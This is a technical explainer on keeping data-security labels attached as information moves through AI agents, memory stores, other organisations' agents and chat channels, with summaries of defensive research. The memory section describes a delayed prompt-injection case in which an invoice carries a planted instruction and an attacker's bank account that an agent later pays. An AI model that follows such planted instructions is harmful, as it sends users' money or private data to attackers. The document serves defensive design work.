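A correct label helps only if it is still attached when an agent acts on the data, which may be days later and in another company. Suppose Alex's agent uses a mail server to fetch Priya's email containing the sales preview. A model summarises it, and the agent saves the summary to its memory. A week later, Alex decides to share the summary with Dana, who works at an outside events agency and is planning the product launch. Alex's agent passes it to the agency's agent, which posts it in a chat channel that both companies use. Marco, who isn't cleared to see the figures, is in that channel.

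The email starts out untrusted, with the readers {Alex, Priya}.

| Hop | What keeps the label | What loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server to client | The server sends the label under a key that the client recognises | The server sends no label, or other software drops the key |
| Through the model | The client gives the summary the join of everything the model read | The client treats the summary as new text |
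| Into memory | The memory stores the label with the text and restores both | The agent saves only the text |
| To the agency's agent | Both companies understand the label, and the agency enforces it | The agency can't interpret the label, or ignores it |
| Into the chat | The agent compares the readers with the channel's members | An earlier hop has already lost the list of readers |

### From the mail server to the client

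A client that doesn't recognise a `_meta` key may ignore it, and a gateway that rebuilds messages from the fields it knows may drop it. Neither causes an error, because a result without a label is valid MCP. The client then has an unlabelled email and must use its default.

Until July 2026, a Model Context Protocol server reached over the web could give the client a session ID to repeat in every request. The server could have kept a running label under that ID, though only for its own data. The July version removed these sessions and the opening handshake, according to the protocol's changelog. Now only the client can hold the context label, and it must send the label with every request for which a server needs it. A client that saves a conversation to reopen later must save the label too.

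Servers that keep state between calls now give the client a handle, an identifier that the client sends back as an ordinary argument. Suppose Alex's agent puts the sales figures in an online spreadsheet and gets back the handle `sheet-17`. The handle looks harmless because it contains no figures, but anyone who uses it may get the figures back. Either the server must store the label with the spreadsheet, or the client must keep a record of what it put there. The client's record doesn't help if a different agent opens the spreadsheet.

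Two other features of the July version create similar problems. A server can answer a request by asking for more information, and the client then repeats the request with the answers added. The answers may be more private than the original request, so the client has to work out the label again. Under the extension for long-running tasks, a server can return a handle and deliver the result later. The conversation may have continued in the meantime, so the client needs to keep a record of the labels on the request that started the task.

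### A precedent in tracing

MCP's tracing keys already travel from system to system in a standard form. Cole (2025) exempted them from the usual prefix rule in *SEP-414* because existing software used the bare names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Cole warned that traces would break if some developers added a prefix and others didn't. The proposal lists seven implementations that followed the convention.

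Labels have this problem now, since GitHub's server and Microsoft's example use different keys for the same information. A standard name would fix that, but a standard would also have to specify what a missing label means, because losing a label may cause a leak, while losing a trace key leaves a gap in a log. Software can copy a trace's identifier from one request to the next, but it has to recalculate a label whenever it combines data.

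### Through the model

No method can compute an exact label for a model's free-text output, because the model may repeat a figure from its input, paraphrase it or let it influence the tone of a sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore calls label propagation through language models an open problem, and concludes that for now the output must carry the labels of all its inputs. Costa and colleagues include the tool descriptions among those inputs.

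This rule works well for the summary of Priya's email, which depends on that email, but badly for the thank-you note to Priya that Alex's client held back earlier, because the note contained nothing from Marco's email.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to release such a note, which would work as follows for the thank-you note.

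1. The model writes the note after reading both emails.
2. The software looks for a smaller set of inputs with a less restrictive label, such as Priya's email alone.
3. It measures how likely the model would have been to write the same note from that smaller set.
4. If the note is nearly as likely, the software discards it and has the model write a new one from Priya's email alone.
5. The new note gets the label of Priya's email, {Alex, Priya}, and the client can send it.

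The measure in step 3 is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. For a text of n tokens to which the model gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The smaller set passes if it raises the perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance, λ.

Step 4 makes the method safe. The search may wrongly conclude that Marco's email didn't matter, or an attacker may mislead it. But the model has not read Marco's email when it writes the second note, so the note can't contain anything from it. A mistake only makes the note worse. (The choice of which emails to leave out still depends on all of them, so a little information can pass through that choice, as in Denning's implicit flows.)

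The method also lets trusted sources vouch for information. If a stranger's web page recommends a command and the university's IT office later confirms it, the model can write the same answer from the IT office's message alone, and the answer becomes trusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama 2, which are now old. They wrote 40 short agent conversations, and in 20 of them the answer did not need the untrusted document. The method improved the label in 17 of those 20 with the smaller model and in 19 with the larger one. It did less well on news articles, improving the label for 57 per cent of the questions where this was possible with the smaller model and 39 per cent with the larger one. In roughly a fifth of the cases where the method relaxed the label, it had left out an article that the answer needed.

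With two labels, such as trusted and untrusted, the method needs about two extra model calls for each answer. Reader lists can require many more because neither of two lists may be stricter than the other. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, all with different labels, giving 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right ones for 86 per cent of the questions, but in the worst case the number of model calls doubles with each additional document. If the answer is known in advance to be public, the client can skip the search and give the model only public documents.

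An attacker can't use this method to make a label less strict, but can stop the method from relaxing one. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that adding distracting text to the context may be enough.

### Estimating influence without writing the answer again

Some newer methods keep the original answer and estimate which inputs influenced it. *GIF* (2026) measures how much a slight change to the model's internal representation of a passage would shift the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can miss a passage that settled the answer. When a model is almost certain of its next word, a slight change to anything it has read makes little difference.

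The Sightline tool uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one token to another. It runs the recorded text through a model once and measures how much attention each part of the model gave to each input. Because a model may attend to a passage without using it, a small classifier trained on labelled examples then decides which inputs influenced the answer. The user sets the average share of influential inputs that Sightline may miss. At a limit of 1 per cent, it ruled out between 44 and 66 per cent of the inputs that had no influence, depending on the model.

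Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on 120 recorded steps of an AgentDojo agent under attack. It removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed about 4 per cent of the real influences. A policy that blocked consequential calls carrying an untrusted label still stopped all 34 of the attackers' calls. The analysis took under a fifth of a second per call. An open model could analyse a closed model's output about as well as its own.

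However, a mistake by Sightline is more serious than one by the regeneration method. If Sightline misses an influence, the client sends the original text, including the secret, under a label that is too lax. Sightline's error rate holds only for calls that resemble the ones used to set it, and an attacker has reason to write text that makes a call unlike those. Xu and colleagues prove that a passage can decide the output even if it receives very little of the model's attention. Sightline would suit a warning or a low-stakes task better than a payroll system.

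### Into memory

Memory lets an attack take effect long after the agent reads the malicious text. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to keep the details of an invoice that contains a planted instruction and the attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the planning model reads the stored invoice, it may follow the instruction. If the memory returns the account number without its label, the payment tool has no basis for refusing it.

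Their system, SPA, stores each result in three parts. Simplified, the summary of Priya's email might look like this:

```
value:       "Sales rose in every region this quarter ..."
label:       untrusted, readers {Alex, Priya}
description: "summary of Priya's sales preview", text, from Monday's request
```

On later requests the planning model sees only the description. The model wrote it when planning the original request, before any tool had returned data, so an attacker who controls the email can't add anything to it. If the new plan needs the summary, the software fetches it and restores its label before checking the plan, so a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted.

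Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests. When an earlier request had stored the item that a later one needed, the agent retrieved it 90 per cent of the time with the label checks on and 95 per cent without them. These rates fall to 73 and 80 per cent if they include cases where the earlier request had stored nothing.

Hiding the stored values from the planning model reduced the task completion rate by only 3 percentage points, while the label checks reduced it by 27.

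The 0.2 per cent attack success rate reported earlier for these tests may be too high. It amounts to about two of 949 runs, and SPA had rejected the plan in two of the recorded successes. But the tests provide little evidence about delayed attacks, because the rate was only 0.6 per cent even when the planning model could read everything in memory and no label checks applied. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks were not designed for memory.

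Most agents have simpler memories. When an agent writes notes to a text file, the notes keep their label only if the client records it elsewhere and reapplies it when the agent reopens the file. Similarly, when a client replaces a long conversation with a summary, the summary has to inherit the conversation's label.

A stored label can also become outdated. Priya may change jobs, or the company may publish the figures. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in which an agent approves a supplier under a risk policy that the company replaced long ago. The old policy came from a trusted author, so an integrity label wouldn't reveal the problem. The ContextNest system keeps a tamper-evident history of each document's versions and records which version the agent read. If an agent's memory kept such a reference with a summary, the agent could check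 the document's current status before reusing the summary.

### Handing data to another agent

An agent may start other agents to do parts of its work. If it could pass a private document to a helper and get back an unlabelled answer, it could easily evade the labels. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software that runs agents and carries out their requests) that prevents this. Messages between agents keep their labels, and the receiving agent must have permission to receive that kind of data.

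When Agent libOS combines data, it keeps the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust and integrity. It never drops an input's label, even when the model seems not to have used that input. Zhang contrasts this choice with the regeneration method, which produces less label creep but needs extra model calls.

The runtime also prevents the model from deciding which destinations are safe. A planted instruction might lead the model to treat a stranger's server as the company's archive. But the runtime checks the server against a list that the host application controls, and by default treats any unlisted destination as untrusted. If a message has several recipients, the runtime checks them all.

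When the list requires the user's approval for sensitive data, the user approves one message to one destination. The approval covers the exact content, its sources and their labels, and it expires after one use. The data keeps its label, so a later message needs new approval. Approving the release of private data also does not make untrusted data trusted.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks. The runtime blocked all 119 forbidden effects and allowed all 119 permitted ones. All 12 runs of longer workflows with a real model were safe and completed their tasks. These tests show that the checks work as designed, but they are too small to estimate how often the runtime would fail in practice.

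Zhang also states that in every system of this kind, the runtime can't stop a trusted recipient from forwarding data it has received.

### Translating labels between organisations

Alex's agent can send the summary to the agency only because Alex has agreed to share it with Dana. The copy it sends therefore has the readers {Alex, Priya, Dana}. The agency's software may have no record of Priya, and may list a different Alex. Both companies need identifiers that mean the same thing to each of them, such as full email addresses. Groups are harder, because only Alex's company knows who is in its sales team. The agency would have to ask Alex's company, or treat the group as empty.

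Levels need translating too. Suppose the company uses low, medium and high, and the agency uses only public and confidential. A safe translation t must never add readers:

readers(t(L)) ⊆ readers(L), for every label L

If outsiders may not see a company's medium data, a medium document sent to an agency has to be labeled "confidential", the same label a high document gets. When the agency sends the document back, the company can't tell whether "confidential" meant medium or high, so it has to choose high. The medium document returns with a stricter label than it left with, although nobody has added anything to it. Sending the original label along with the translated one would avoid this.

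Alex's company owns the figures and can decide who may read them, but the agency has to decide for itself how far to trust what it receives. Priya is Alex's colleague, but the agency doesn't know her. The agency can make its own judgement from a record of who wrote the text and which systems handled it, whereas a "trusted" label alone only passes on somebody else's.

A label that lists readers can also reveal to the agency who in Alex's company has access to unpublished sales figures. The sender may prefer to name only the agency's own staff.

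### What SMCP's security context includes

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension of MCP that attaches a "security context" to every tool call. This context is the most complete format discussed here for passing security information along a chain of agents and tools, but it lacks much of what a label would need.

| What the receiver needs to know | What SMCP provides | What is missing |
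|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the request? | The chain of delegation from the user to the current agent | Little |
| Who may read the data? | One sensitivity level for the call | A list of readers, and separate labels for separate fields |
| How far can it trust the data? | The sender's identity and a risk level for the task | Who could have written the data |
| What may it do with the data? | Rules for each tool on storage, agent memory and model training | A rule for summaries and other derived data |

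The rules on use go beyond the labels described so far. In an example by Hou and colleagues, a sales tool's rules allow long-term storage of its results but forbid agents from putting them in long-term memory. A rule like this could have kept the sales figures out of the memory of Alex's agent, but the agent got them from an email, which carries no such rule. The format also doesn't specify whether a ban on remembering the figures covers a summary of them.

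A tool's owner can also attach conditions to a permission, such as masking personal details. The tool's signed reply records which sensitivity level and data policy it applied. The receiver can check this record later, though it doesn't prove that the tool followed the policy.

SMCP depends on infrastructure that the two companies may not share. Every user, agent and server needs an identity code from a common registry, and a policy engine has to judge each call. SMCP also ties the security context to a session and cancels that context when the session ends. Since MCP no longer has protocol-level sessions, each request would have to carry the security context and evidence of who sent the request. SMCP's identifier for the whole chain of calls could still connect the requests, much as a trace does. Hou and colleagues give a worked example and list the risks the design should reduce, but report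 no experiments.

Even a perfect label format protects the summary only if the agency enforces the label. Alex's company can require this in a contract, and attestation might one day let it check what software the agency runs. Without either, the company's client should assume it loses control of the summary once it is sent, and send only what the company would accept the agency passing on. The client should treat the agency's replies as untrusted, and as private as the most private data it has sent there.

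### Into the chat

If the label has survived, the agency's agent compares {Alex, Priya, Dana} with the channel's members and finds that Marco isn't on the label. It would normally ask its own user, Dana, for permission, but Dana has no authority to show Marco the figures, which belong to Alex's company. A shared format would therefore also have to name someone who may relax the label and give the agency's agent a way to reach that person. SMCP's chain of delegation leads back to a user, but that user isn't necessarily the owner of the data.

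If any earlier hop has lost the label, the agent finds nothing to check and posts the summary.

Posting data to a chat channel usually removes its label, because an ordinary chat message contains only text. The next agent to read the channel gets whatever label the chat server supplies, which at best lists the channel's members as the permitted readers. That list can grow, and if the service shows old messages to new members, someone who joins next month can read the data even though no agent sent it to them.
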